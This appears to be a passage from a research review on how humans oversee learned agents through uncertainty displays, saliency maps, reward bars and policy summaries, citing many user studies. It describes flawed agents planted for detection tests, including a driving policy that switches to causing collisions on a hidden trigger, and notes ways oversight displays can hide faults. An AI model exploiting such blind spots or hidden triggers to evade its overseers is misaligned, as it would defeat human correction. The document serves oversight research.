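The most common way to show uncertainty is an interval that covers, say, 95% of the possible values. *Uncertainty Visualization* (Padilla, Kay and Hullman, 2020) reports that both experts and novices find intervals hard to interpret, and that the errors persist even after extensive instruction. People also tend to treat a boundary as a sharp division, for example by assuming that a place just outside the danger zone on a map is safe.

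Intervals have another problem when returns fall into two clumps. At the stairwell, the middle 95% of returns runs from −100 to 100, as it would for any chance of a fall between 2.5% and 97.5%. Readers therefore can't use the interval to tell a fairly safe corridor from a deadly one.

A density plot, like those in the lineup tests of faulty data, shows the whole distribution. A quantile dot plot divides the distribution into equally likely portions and draws a dot for each. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. Here are the two estimates at the loading bay:

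```
               left     right
 100 to 110    ●
  90 to 100    ●
  80 to 90     ●
  70 to 80     ●●
  60 to 70     ●●
  50 to 60     ●●●      ●●●
  40 to 50     ●●●      ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●
  30 to 40     ●●
  20 to 30     ●●
  10 to 20     ●
   0 to 10     ●
 −10 to 0      ●
```

A viewer can see that one of the 20 dots for left is below zero, which is the 5% chance calculated above. The bell curve wrongly places the top dot above 100, which no return in this warehouse can exceed.

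A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible value for each action. Left's value would jump up and down while right's hardly moved, and the viewer could count how often left's was higher. The viewer would need to watch for a while, because a few frames give only a rough count.

### Paying for a new player

Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested these four displays on a decision much like the overseer's. Their 622 participants on Mechanical Turk played a fantasy sports game in which each chart showed forecasts of a team's score with and without a new player. Participants first estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the new player, the same kind of quantity as the 53% at the loading bay. They then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for the player,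 in the hope of winning a $3.17 million award.

Without the player, the team had a 50% chance of winning. Someone who wants the most money on average should therefore pay if

$$P(\text{win with player}) > 0.5 + \frac{1}{3.17} \approx 0.815$$

For the first question, this means more than 74 times out of 100. The same rule applies to other interventions that have a fixed cost and improve the odds of an all-or-nothing outcome, such as sending someone to help a robot.

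Each participant used one type of display for 32 scored trials. In half of them, a line marked the mean of each forecast. The distributions were also three times as wide in half the trials, but the axis stayed the same. The table shows the results for charts without mean lines.

| Display | Average error in the estimate | Decisions with narrow distributions | Decisions with wide distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
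| Quantile dot plot | 8.6 points | Paid too readily | Paid too readily |
| Density plot | 12.4 points | Close to the best rule | Paid too readily, but among the least biased |
| Animated outcomes | 14.0 points | Too reluctant to pay | Paid too readily |
| Interval | 14.8 points | Too reluctant to pay | Paid too readily, but among the least biased |

Participants made the most accurate estimates with dot plots but the best decisions overall with density plots. The width of the distributions mattered more than the type of display. With wide distributions, the average participant was equally likely to pay or not when the chance of winning was about 72%, although the price was justified only at 81.5%. Paying at 72% loses about $0.3 million in game money on average. With narrow distributions, the average participant's threshold was within a percentage point of the optimal one. Mean lines usually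 made decisions slightly worse, by about two percentage points, but they removed the bias of dot plots with narrow distributions.

The participants' own descriptions help explain this. Of the 442 people who gave informative answers, 62% judged how far apart the two distributions were without mentioning their width. Only 8% related the distance to the width. 36% estimated how much of a distribution lay beyond the score needed to win, which is a good method for the decision but doesn't answer the question about 100 games. People could use several methods, and 29% switched during the experiment. Among those who saw animations, just 16% counted how often the two outcomes changed order, although this was the best way to make the estimate.

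The distance between two actions' estimated values is a bad way to compare them on its own. A lead of 20 points, with a standard deviation of 30 for each estimate, gives a 68% chance that the leading action is better. A lead of 2 points with standard deviations of 2 gives 76%. The first lead looks ten times as large but is weaker evidence. On a fixed axis, the wide distributions shown to participants were three times as far apart as narrow ones with the same odds, which is probably why people paid too readily. A fixed scale prevents the false changes that rescaling causes, but not this mistake. A program could calculate the probability that the leading action is better and print it next to the chart.

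The experiment used symmetrical distributions and small cash bonuses, so it doesn't show how operators would judge the returns at the stairwell, which cluster around two values, or how they would act when a mistake could injure someone.

### Chart type and the taste for risk

Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley (2019), in *Let's Gamble*, studied simpler charts that show a single probability. In their first experiment, 406 participants each saw one of five chart types and estimated the chance of winning a lottery. An icon array, in which people can count the coloured symbols, gave the best results. Area charts, which show the chance as the filled part of a circle or triangle, gave the worst. The last column below shows the study's fitted formulas applied to a 24% chance, the network's implied risk of a fall at the stairwell.

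| Chart | Exactly right | Average error | Typical reading of a 24% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon array | 73% | 4.6 points | 27% |
| Pie chart | 60% | 5.9 points | 28% |
| Bar | 39% | 8.3 points | 30% |
| Triangle | 14% | 10.5 points | 35% |
| Circle | 11% | 15.0 points | 38% |

In the second experiment, 300 people chose between lotteries and guaranteed payments. A sixth group saw the odds as text. The study measured attitudes to risk as

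$$\text{RRP} = \frac{ev - ce}{|ev|}$$

where $ev$ is the lottery's average payout and $ce$ is the guaranteed payment that a person considers just as good. For example, a 50% chance of 50 points is worth 25 points on average. Someone who wants 30 guaranteed points to give it up has a score of −0.2, and negative scores mean a taste for risk.

The median score was zero for icon arrays and slightly positive for text, pies and bars. It was −0.05 for circles and −0.66 for triangles. The triangle score is so extreme that it may be a misprint, but triangles were also at the risk-seeking end in the statistical comparisons. With every chart, people took risks when the chance of winning was low and avoided them when it was high.

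The experiments only loosely link accurate reading to sensible decisions. Icon arrays did best in both, but circles produced the largest reading errors while triangles produced the most gambling. Bancilhon and colleagues also hesitate to call any group's decisions better, because the right amount of risk depends on the situation. The lotteries offered only gains, while an overseer mostly worries about losses. In a later chapter, *Evaluating Visualization Decision-Making with Cognitive Models*, Bancilhon, Padilla and Ottley explain that people tend to accept a small certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a large one. An operator with this tendency would stop robots too often for rare dangers.

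### Why accurate readers can decide badly

Most evaluations don't measure decisions well. *In Pursuit of Error*, a survey of 86 user studies of uncertainty displays, found that the studies tended to score accuracy instead of decision quality. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) warns that decision studies can also mislead if participants lack any of the information they need for a rational choice, including the loss from each outcome.

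The accuracy of people's estimates doesn't always match the quality of their decisions, partly because a decision depends only on whether the estimate falls above or below a threshold. In the sports game, someone who mistook a 95% chance of a higher score for 80% would still correctly buy the player, while someone who mistook 72% for 76% would waste the money despite a much smaller error. Many participants who made poor estimates did decide well. They may have used different shortcuts for the two tasks, or tried harder on the decisions because Kale and colleagues paid bonuses only for those.

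Someone who reads a chart accurately can also be misled if the estimate it shows is wrong. Suppose a worker can carry the parcel past the stairwell, which guarantees the delivery but carries a penalty equivalent to 60 points. Intervening is then worth 40 points, and leaving the robot alone is worth $100 - 200p$, where $p$ is the chance of a fall, so the worker should step in if $p$ is above 30%. The network's estimate implies 24%. An overseer who reads this as 27% from an icon array will leave the robot alone, and one who reads it as 38% from a circle will send the worker. The true chance is 70%, so the chart that was read less accurately happens to lead to the better decision.

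### Colours that fade with uncertainty

Dot plots for 200 crossings would take up too much space, so map designers often show uncertainty with colour. A bivariate map uses one property of colour, such as hue, for the value and another, such as saturation, for the uncertainty. In *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes* (2018), Correll, Moritz and Heer proposed using fewer colours as uncertainty grows. A palette for values from −100 to 100 might have eight colours for the most certain estimates, then four, then two, and a single grey for the least certain. Estimates of 90 and −90 would then both appear grey if they were very uncertain.

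In their online experiment, people gave uncertainty more weight in decisions when they used these palettes than when they used bivariate maps. Ndlovu, Shrestha and Harrison (2023), in *Taken By Surprise?*, tested 300 people, who did at least as well with the palettes as with ordinary maps when selecting places by their rates. Neither result shows that the palettes hide the right differences.

*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) tested this with images modelled on colour-blindness tests. Each had about 1,000 dots, a fifth of which formed a digit. Every dot represented an uncertain estimate, and the experiment varied both the uncertainty and the average difference between the digit and its background. The 137 participants named the digit or said they saw none. Ideally, the digit would be visible exactly when a statistical test would detect the difference.

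On bivariate maps, uncertainty had no measurable effect on whether people saw the digit, so these maps did no better than maps that left uncertainty out. The value-suppressing palette did hide digits, but not in proportion to the evidence. At the highest uncertainty, it turned the whole image a single colour, hiding even large, statistically reliable differences. According to *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024), the underlying problem is that what the palette hides depends on its scale, so the designer needs to know in advance which pattern to suppress.

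Maps made from samples came closer to the ideal. One version filled each dot with a grid of 50 possible values, each in its own colour, and another blended the 50 colours into one. The digit gradually faded as uncertainty grew, but it was too faint when the estimates were certain and too visible when they were uncertain. Blending worked about as well as the grid, but it can produce colours that don't appear in the legend.

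Hiding uncertain patterns makes sense for someone reading a map of disease rates, who might otherwise mistake noise for a real difference. But an overseer needs to notice where the policy is uncertain. The policy is most likely to be wrong at the loading bay crossing, and a palette that turns the crossing grey makes it easy to overlook. A separate map of the networks' disagreement, or a large mark on each uncertain crossing, would draw more attention to it.

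### Unfamiliar states and shared errors

Disagreement between networks can expose an unfamiliar state, but not an error that all the networks share. Suppose someone removed the railing around the stairwell after the training runs, and the robots' sensors don't detect railings. Five networks trained on those runs might now estimate the value of going left at 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54. The average is 52 and the standard deviation is 1.6, but the true value is −40.

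Every display of this disagreement would make the estimate look trustworthy. The interval would be short, the dots would sit in one tight stack, and the value-suppressing palette would use its full range of colours. An overseer with limited time would probably check the loading bay first. Training fifty networks instead of five wouldn't help, because they would all learn from the same outdated runs. This coherent error also makes a heatmap look smooth.

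A predicted distribution of returns would also be wrong, but it would be more useful. Shown as a quantile dot plot, it would have about five of its 20 dots at −100 and 15 at 100. An overseer who considers one fall in four unacceptable would stop the robot, even though the average of 52 looks good. The correct plot would have 14 dots at −100, but the network can't learn this without runs recorded after the railing came down.

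## User studies in which people judge learned agents

In studies that use hills, lotteries or sports forecasts, the experimenter controls the data and knows the right answer. Both are harder to achieve with learned agents. Participants look at a trained policy, usually in a video game or simulated traffic, and say where it is weak, what its goal is or what went wrong. These tasks differ so much that 84% correct in one study may be less impressive than 65% in another.

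### Finding weak regions

Groß and colleagues tested their Racetrack tool on 20 people who already knew how reinforcement learning works. The participants read a manual, spent one to two hours with the tool and looked for regions where a policy was weak or dangerous. On the multiple-choice questions about single policies, 84% of their answers were correct.

Participants then compared policies saved at different stages of training. When the researchers suggested regions where further training might have made the policy worse, participants identified 80% of them correctly. When participants had to find such regions themselves, and so could pick the most obvious example, 95% of their answers were correct. They also chose the best of nine discount factors. About four in five picked one of the two values the researchers considered good, compared with two in nine expected from guessing.

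These scores are encouraging, but the study had no control group. The same people might have done as well by replaying a few dozen runs. They also worked with several glyphs, and the study compared their preferences but not their accuracy by glyph. Most preferred the simple drop, while 30%, mostly the more experienced participants, chose the full Q-Glyph.

The driving study by Gros and colleagues split 68 students into two equal groups and gave both groups recorded runs of a learned driving policy. One group had the full tool, which included ring glyphs that count crashes and near-crashes, a filter for finding particular situations, and arrows for the car's velocity and acceleration. The control group saw the recorded paths and a mark wherever chance had disturbed the car's movement.

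In the first part, students had 20 minutes to classify seven situations. They had to decide, for example, whether a crash was still avoidable and whether the car had escaped through its own action or by luck. The tool group did better on all but one question, but none of the differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.08). This is a weak result for a tool that coloured critical states red, since "critical" was part of most of the correct answers. But with 34 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 34 percentage points or more on a single question, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

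In the second part, students had 30 minutes to find and explain an example of each type of situation. The tool group gave about 15% more correct answers than the control group and explained 90% of them correctly, a 22% improvement. Both differences were significant at the 99% level.

The filter may account for much of the improvement. It let students list every situation in which the car was one step from a crash, while the control group had to look through the runs. The study can't separate the filter's effect from that of the coloured rings or the arrows, but for someone searching 200 warehouse crossings, a good filter could matter more than any choice of colours.

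### Telling a sound agent from a flawed one

Some flaws don't show up in an agent's behaviour until its surroundings change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, tried to expose such a flaw with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Their method blurs a small patch of the game screen and measures how much the output changes:

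$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the screen image, $I'_{ij}$ is the same image with a blur around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the list of scores the network uses to calculate its action probabilities. Replacing $\pi_u$ with the value estimate $V$ gives a second map, which shows the parts of the image that the network's prediction of future reward depends on.

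To make a flawed agent, the researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. These encoded an expert agent's most likely move. An agent that learned to copy the expert could read that move from the pixels and ignore the game. A control agent trained with random values in the same pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Both agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

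Thirty-one students watched videos of two agents playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18, and 21 students recognised that the flawed agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. At least three of those 21 therefore recognised this but didn't conclude that the other agent was more robust.

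Everyone watched the plain videos first, so part of the improvement could come from seeing the agents a second time. The study also used only one pair of agents, and the flaw suited the display because the hint pixels sat at the edge of the screen, where a bright spot looks out of place. If a warehouse robot ignored the railing around a stairwell, the map would stay dark there, as it does over irrelevant objects. A missing highlight is probably harder to notice than a misplaced one, just as an O among Qs is harder to find than a Q among Os.

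Experts can notice a missing highlight if they know what the agent ought to watch. Greydanus and colleagues saw that their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents tracked the corridors but not the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that the agents received no penalty for being caught.

Counterfactual states, which are altered game screens on which the agent would have acted differently, may be a better way to show what an agent overlooks. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Olson and colleagues showed non-experts counterfactual states for a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. The share of people who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

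Saliency maps are still popular, but careful tests of them are rare. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers typically produce the maps for a single agent in a few states and interpret them by eye.

### Working out an agent's aims

An overseer may also want to know what a policy is trading off. A single Q-value doesn't contain this information, but a network can learn a separate value for each type of reward $c$ and add them up:

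$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Reward decomposition splits an agent's value estimate by type of reward, and designers usually draw the parts as bars. At the stairwell, the estimate of 52 for going left would split into a bar of +76 for deliveries and one of −24 for falls. An overseer could then see that the network predicts a fall about one time in four, which the total doesn't show.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 students with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. The students predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group got no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars for six types of reward, and one saw both. At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers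 scored these descriptions.

Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The advantage of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

The most interesting result concerns a fault in the agent's value estimates. The training method, SARSA, learns the value of a policy as it behaves during training, including its random exploratory moves. Some of those moves hit friendly units, so the network learned to predict heavy penalties for hurting friends, even for attacks on enemies. The random moves stopped after training, but the pessimistic estimates remained. The finished agent attacked friends only when it had no other choice, so its behaviour did not reveal the fault.

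Eight people in the study noticed the fault, and all of them had seen reward bars. Roughly half the participants saw bars, so if the bars had made no difference, the probability that all eight had seen them would be about 0.4%. Still, only about one in eight people with bars noticed the fault. The other participants saw no value estimates, so the result is a good argument for showing the estimates, in whatever form.

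More information didn't always help. At three decision points, the group with both saliency maps and reward bars made the worst predictions, and the control group made the best. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At another decision point, everyone who had only the reward bars predicted the wrong action. The agent's choice there depended on its own health, and people needed the saliency maps to see how much weight the network gave to health.

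Later results have been more favorable to reward bars than to saliency maps. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined the bars with policy summaries, which are short selections of moments from an agent's recorded runs. They chose bars because a 2021 study by Huber and others had added saliency maps to such summaries and found little benefit.

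Researchers ran two experiments and analysed answers from 127 people in the first, which used a simulated highway, and 159 in the second, which used Pac-Man. Each game had several agents with different priorities. Participants compared pairs of aims, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent. Some participants saw moments that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had picked as important, and others saw a random sample. Half the conditions also showed reward bars.

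The bars improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS selection helped in Pac-Man when there were no bars, but made no clear difference in the highway game. Small differences in priority remained hard to see. One highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the table shows how many people ranked these correctly.

| What participants saw | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
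| Important moments with reward bars | 55% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% |
| Important moments as video | 26% |
| Random moments as video | 18% |

Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so people without bars did no better than chance. For a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred ghosts to ordinary pills, even the best group scored only 31%.

People with bars saw still images while the others saw video, so the groups differed in whether they could see movement as well as in whether they had value estimates. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited their task too well, since a tall bar for speed makes the answer almost obvious. Bars would be much less useful for finding the stairwell error, where the network correctly treats falls as bad but greatly underestimates how often they happen.

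The rule for choosing important moments can also hide flaws. On the highway, HIGHLIGHTS picked states with a large difference between the best and worst Q-values. In Pac-Man, it picked states with a large action gap, the difference between the best and second-best Q-values. The warehouse crossing, with estimates of 52, 50, 30 and −10, scores 62 by the first rule and 2 by the second. A summary based on the action gap would almost certainly leave out the crossing and every other near-tie, so an overseer who watched it could conclude that the policy is always decisive.

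Researchers have since extended summaries to groups of agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about agents' coordination more accurately with a new kind of summary than with a simpler one.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the best later comparison of explanation types. The study used four Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly. For each question, the 100 online participants saw a game state with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing.

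| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Text describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people misread the maps because the features they consider important for a goal differ from those the network uses. Someone who sees a highlighted ghost may assume that the agent is hunting it or fleeing from it, and the map is the same in both cases.

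The chart of expected rewards displays value estimates spread out over time. It worked for only one of the four goals. About half the participants recognised the agent that was trying to die, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. The other three agents all expected positive rewards, so participants had to work out the goal from the size and timing of the rewards, and their accuracy was close to chance.

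This is direct evidence that a policy with the wrong goal can be hard to recognise from its value estimates. The bars in the earlier studies may have done better because each had a label, such as "eating ghosts". But designers can only label rewards they have separated out, so the labels wouldn't reveal a goal they never thought of.

Participants in the study by Towers and colleagues were also overconfident, and how easy they found an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. When participants saw the text describing the next action, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose. Satisfaction surveys and questions about which glyph people prefer are therefore poor substitutes for scored tasks.

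### Finding a planted fault or a harmful update

In the studies closest to debugging, researchers plant a fault and ask people to find it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) describes a system that finds video clips matching conditions the user chooses from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4". In a preliminary study with 40 laypeople, about 90% chose the correct answer on four of six questions that tested whether they understood the queries.

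The flawed agent drove a simulated car normally until the car was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen. A second policy then took over and tried to cause collisions. Thirteen graduate students watched two examples and guessed what triggered the change. Eight then checked their guesses with queries, while the other five had 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. A completely correct answer scored three points.

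The average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with queries and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with the fixed clips. Four of the eight students with queries gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five with fixed clips. The drop is partly due to the scoring. Students who listed the exact trigger among several guesses got two points at first, but the final answer had to be a single guess, which could not score two points.

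The students' behavior is more informative than the averages. Four of the five with fixed clips had the right trigger among their initial guesses, but three of them gave it up for a broader, partly correct one. To test whether lane 2 mattered, they needed to see the car next to another one in a different lane, and they couldn't ask for such a clip. The study had thirteen participants, and one of the system's designers interviewed each of them, so it can't show how large the benefit is. But it gives a plausible reason for the benefit, which is that people need to look for cases that would prove their guesses wrong.

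Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used generated images to explain agents' failures in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will change after an action. They trained a second world model to work backwards and generate a picture of what the scene should have looked like for the agent to take the right action.

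The agents made coffee in a simple two-dimensional world. After training, the researchers changed the world so that the agents failed, then asked 70 online participants to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. A random guess would be right one time in 16. All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the failure. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot.

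| Change to the environment | With generated images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a large gain, and it took no extra time, since both groups spent a little over three and a half minutes per failure. But Singh and colleagues had deliberately overfitted each agent to a world that never changed, so its world model had learned what that one world looked like. This let the treatment group compare pictures of the world before and after the change. A control group given an ordinary screenshot of the original world, which takes no world model to produce, might have done just as well.

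The method also depends on what the agent can perceive, so it couldn't reveal the missing railing at the stairwell.

A policy can also get worse when someone tries to improve it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants watched an agent collect coloured balls in a small grid with patches of lava, and corrected its moves. A program then proposed another policy that agreed with the corrections, which could be better or worse overall. This happened five times. The researchers analysed results from 280 people in four groups:

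- The control group learned that the agent had changed but saw no demonstration, and had to accept the change.
- The same-board group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections.
- The random-board group saw them on a randomly chosen board.
- The contrast group saw them on the board where their scores differed most.

When an update made the policy worse on average across 18 boards, the contrast group made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group, which was worse than chance. The same-board group had seen the new policy on the board where their corrections applied, which is where it was most likely to look like an improvement. When the update had helped on that board, they judged its effect there correctly more often than the contrast group did (89.8% against 77.7%). The groups were about equally satisfied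 with what they saw.

All three groups with demonstrations saw the same kind of animation, so the choice of board explains the 31-percentage-point difference. In Reda and Szafir's lineups, results with rainbow and single-hue colour scales differed by only six points. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but someone with limited time to improve an oversight display should probably spend it on choosing which states to show.

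The contrast method relied on a program that had the true scoring rule and could run both policies on every board. In the warehouse, the program would have to run the old and new robots at all 200 crossings and compare what actually happened. If it compared value estimates instead, and both networks estimated 52 for the corridor past the stairwell, it would find no difference there and never show that crossing.

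The most different board can also be unrepresentative. An update that helps slightly at 199 crossings and causes falls at one would look terrible in this display, even if it raised the average return. An overseer who cares about safety may want such a display, but the participants had to answer a different question.

### The missing experiment

In nearly all of these comparisons, one condition included information that the other lacked. The driving tool added velocities and a filter, the Atari students worked first without saliency maps and then with them, and Singh and colleagues gave only one group a picture of the expected world. Such studies can show that a kind of information is useful, but not whether bars display it better than colours or arrows.

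In their 2019 strategy game study, Anderson and colleagues drew value estimates as bars and saliency maps as colours. If bars had helped more, it could have been because value estimates are more useful or because bars are easier to read. To find out, they would have needed a group that saw the same value estimates as coloured cells, with the same scale and rounding. The study of policy updates, by contrast, kept the form constant and changed the information.

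Most of the studies also provide little evidence about false alarms, because participants knew that something was wrong with the agent, as when they looked for the highway trigger or the missing coffee ingredient. Solomon and colleagues mixed helpful and harmful updates, which is closer to real oversight.

Rachum and colleagues review earlier studies of flawed agents and conclude that none directly compared explanation methods on a controlled set of malfunctions. For a benchmark that would, they propose planting faults such as a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, or a temperature sensor that reads five degrees too high. An AI coding agent then tries to repair the policy using one explanation method, and the method's score is the performance of the repaired policy. For comparison, the coding agent also tries the repair without any explanation method, and with a plain description of the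 fault.

The proposal by Rachum and colleagues has no results yet, and it wouldn't settle the question of visual encodings because it compares methods, such as saliency maps and decision trees, that contain different information. A coding agent can also read a table of Q-values directly, so it may detect a small dip that a colour scale would hide from a person. Rachum and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to people.

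None of the studies described here planted flaws in policies and varied the visual channel while keeping the value estimates the same. No other published experiment seems to have done so either, including in 2025 and 2026. The Racetrack study had suitable material because it showed the same policies with three glyphs. But the glyphs discard different amounts of information, so even comparing accuracy by glyph would not have separated the effect of the visual channel from the effect of the lost information.

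A minimal study would need two visual encodings and two flaws. Participants could see the four Q-values at each crossing as either bars or coloured cells. Some warehouses would have a region where the Q-values are nearly tied and the policy keeps changing direction, others would have a small group of impossibly high estimates, and the rest would have no flaw. The perception experiments suggest that bars would be better for detecting the near-ties, while colours might be good enough for the impossible estimates and quicker to scan.

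If bars worked better for both flaws, designers should use bars. If the better channel depended on the flaw, that would be evidence that some encodings systematically hide some flaws. This second result is much harder to establish. A researcher needs about 300 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% correct between two channels. Detecting that one channel's advantage is 15 points larger for one flaw than for the other takes about 1,200, because the researcher has to compare two differences, each with its own error. The largest single experiment described here had 280 participants, but each person could judge several warehouses, so a study of this size is quite feasible.

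## Experiments that change only how a model explanation is drawn

Researchers haven't yet compared bars with colours for showing an agent's value estimates, but they have run similar experiments on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and predictors, which estimate a number such as a house price. These simpler systems make one decision at a time, so it is easier to keep the numbers fixed and change only the drawing.

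Most of these drawings show feature importance. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a loan applicant's age, and its importance is a number for how much it contributed to one particular output. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, describe two popular methods. LIME makes altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them. SHAP starts from the model's average output $b$ and divides the rest of the output among the features:

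$$f(x) = b + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \cdots + \phi_n$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for input $x$, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. Suppose the warehouse robot's network estimates a value of 30 for the average crossing and 52 for the one beside the stairwell. SHAP might attribute +26 to the short distance to the customer, +6 to a light load and −10 to a narrow corridor. These contributions and the average of 30 add up to the network's estimate of 52, whether or not that estimate is right.

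### Masks, contours and heatmaps

For images, feature importance is drawn as a saliency map, like those for the Atari agents. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed such maps to 90 people. A third saw masks, which show only the pixels above a threshold, a third saw contours, which are lines of equal importance, and a third saw heatmaps. In each of 60 trials, participants looked at nine versions of one map, drawn with different settings, and picked all those that captured the object in a photo.

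The type of drawing had no clear effect on its own, but it mattered more when the map and the object overlapped well. Zhao and colleagues measured overlap as the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered together. For each 0.1 increase in overlap, people accepted about 0.85 more contour versions, 0.80 more heatmaps and 0.44 more masks. People apparently ignored faint regions around the object in a heatmap, which they couldn't do with a mask because a mask gives every visible pixel the same weight.

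A mask also contains less information than a heatmap, so this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison of Racetrack glyphs. Comparing contours with heatmaps is fairer because both show graded values, and there was no significant difference between them.

People accepted more versions when the map covered too much (3.59 of the nine on average) than when it covered too little (2.41), although the instructions had asked them to check for both kinds of mismatch. They were most lenient towards oversized maps drawn as contours or heatmaps.

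Whether this leniency is dangerous depends on what the coloured region means. An oversized region leads to a few unnecessary checks if it marks crossings where the robot might fall. But if it marks crossings that the network classifies as safe, it may include the stairwell, and a viewer who mainly checks that the safe crossings are coloured would accept the region.

People also tended to accept oversized maps at higher thresholds, which shrink the visible region. A designer who adjusts the threshold until the picture looks right can therefore make a poor map look well matched.

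### Coloured words and two remedies

Model explanations for text often colour the background of each word, with a deeper red for greater importance. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked 50 online workers to rate how important a word had been to a model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person rated one word in each of 150 sentences. They chose the colours at random, so any effect of the word itself on the ratings had to come from the reader.

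Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured background. They were higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, lower for words in long sentences, and rose gradually over the 150 sentences. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they saw no reason for it to matter.

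Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, then with 60 people who saw importance values from a real attribution method. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, while most of the other effects appeared in only one or two of them.

The last study also compared two remedies. In the first, a program used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated ones redder. The second replaced the colours with bars of equal width, one for each word.

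| Display | Distortion from word length | Drift in ratings over time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colours | Yes | Slight, not significant in this study |
| Corrected colours | Yes, in a different and equally strong form | None |
| Bars | None | Slight, in the opposite direction |

Bars clearly solved the problem of word length. The evidence that corrected colours stopped the drift is weak, because ordinary colours showed no significant drift in this study either. Neither bars nor corrected colours stopped people from judging a word relative to the other words in its sentence.

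The bars replaced colour with length and also gave every word the same amount of space, so coloured squares of equal size might have worked as well. A heatmap with equal cells already gives every value the same space, but a warehouse plan drawn to scale doesn't, because a long corridor gets more colour than a short one with the same value.

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested 100 people and found that the colours of neighbouring words affected how important a word seemed. With random colours, people's ratings moved towards the importance shown for the word on the left if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", and away from it if they were unrelated. The pattern was different when the colours showed real importance values, so the effect would be hard to correct for. If people treat neighbouring crossings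 as belonging together, a slight dip at one of them may look even smaller.

### Three charts of the same contributions

SHAP values usually appear in one of three charts. A bar chart starts every contribution at zero, while a waterfall plot starts each one where the last ended. Here are the contributions at the stairwell crossing, with one block for every two points:

```
Bar chart (line at zero)
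distance         +26       |█████████████
light load        +6       |███
narrow corridor  −10  █████|

Waterfall plot (line at 30, the average estimate)
distance         +26  |█████████████
light load        +6  |             ███
narrow corridor  −10  |           █████
```

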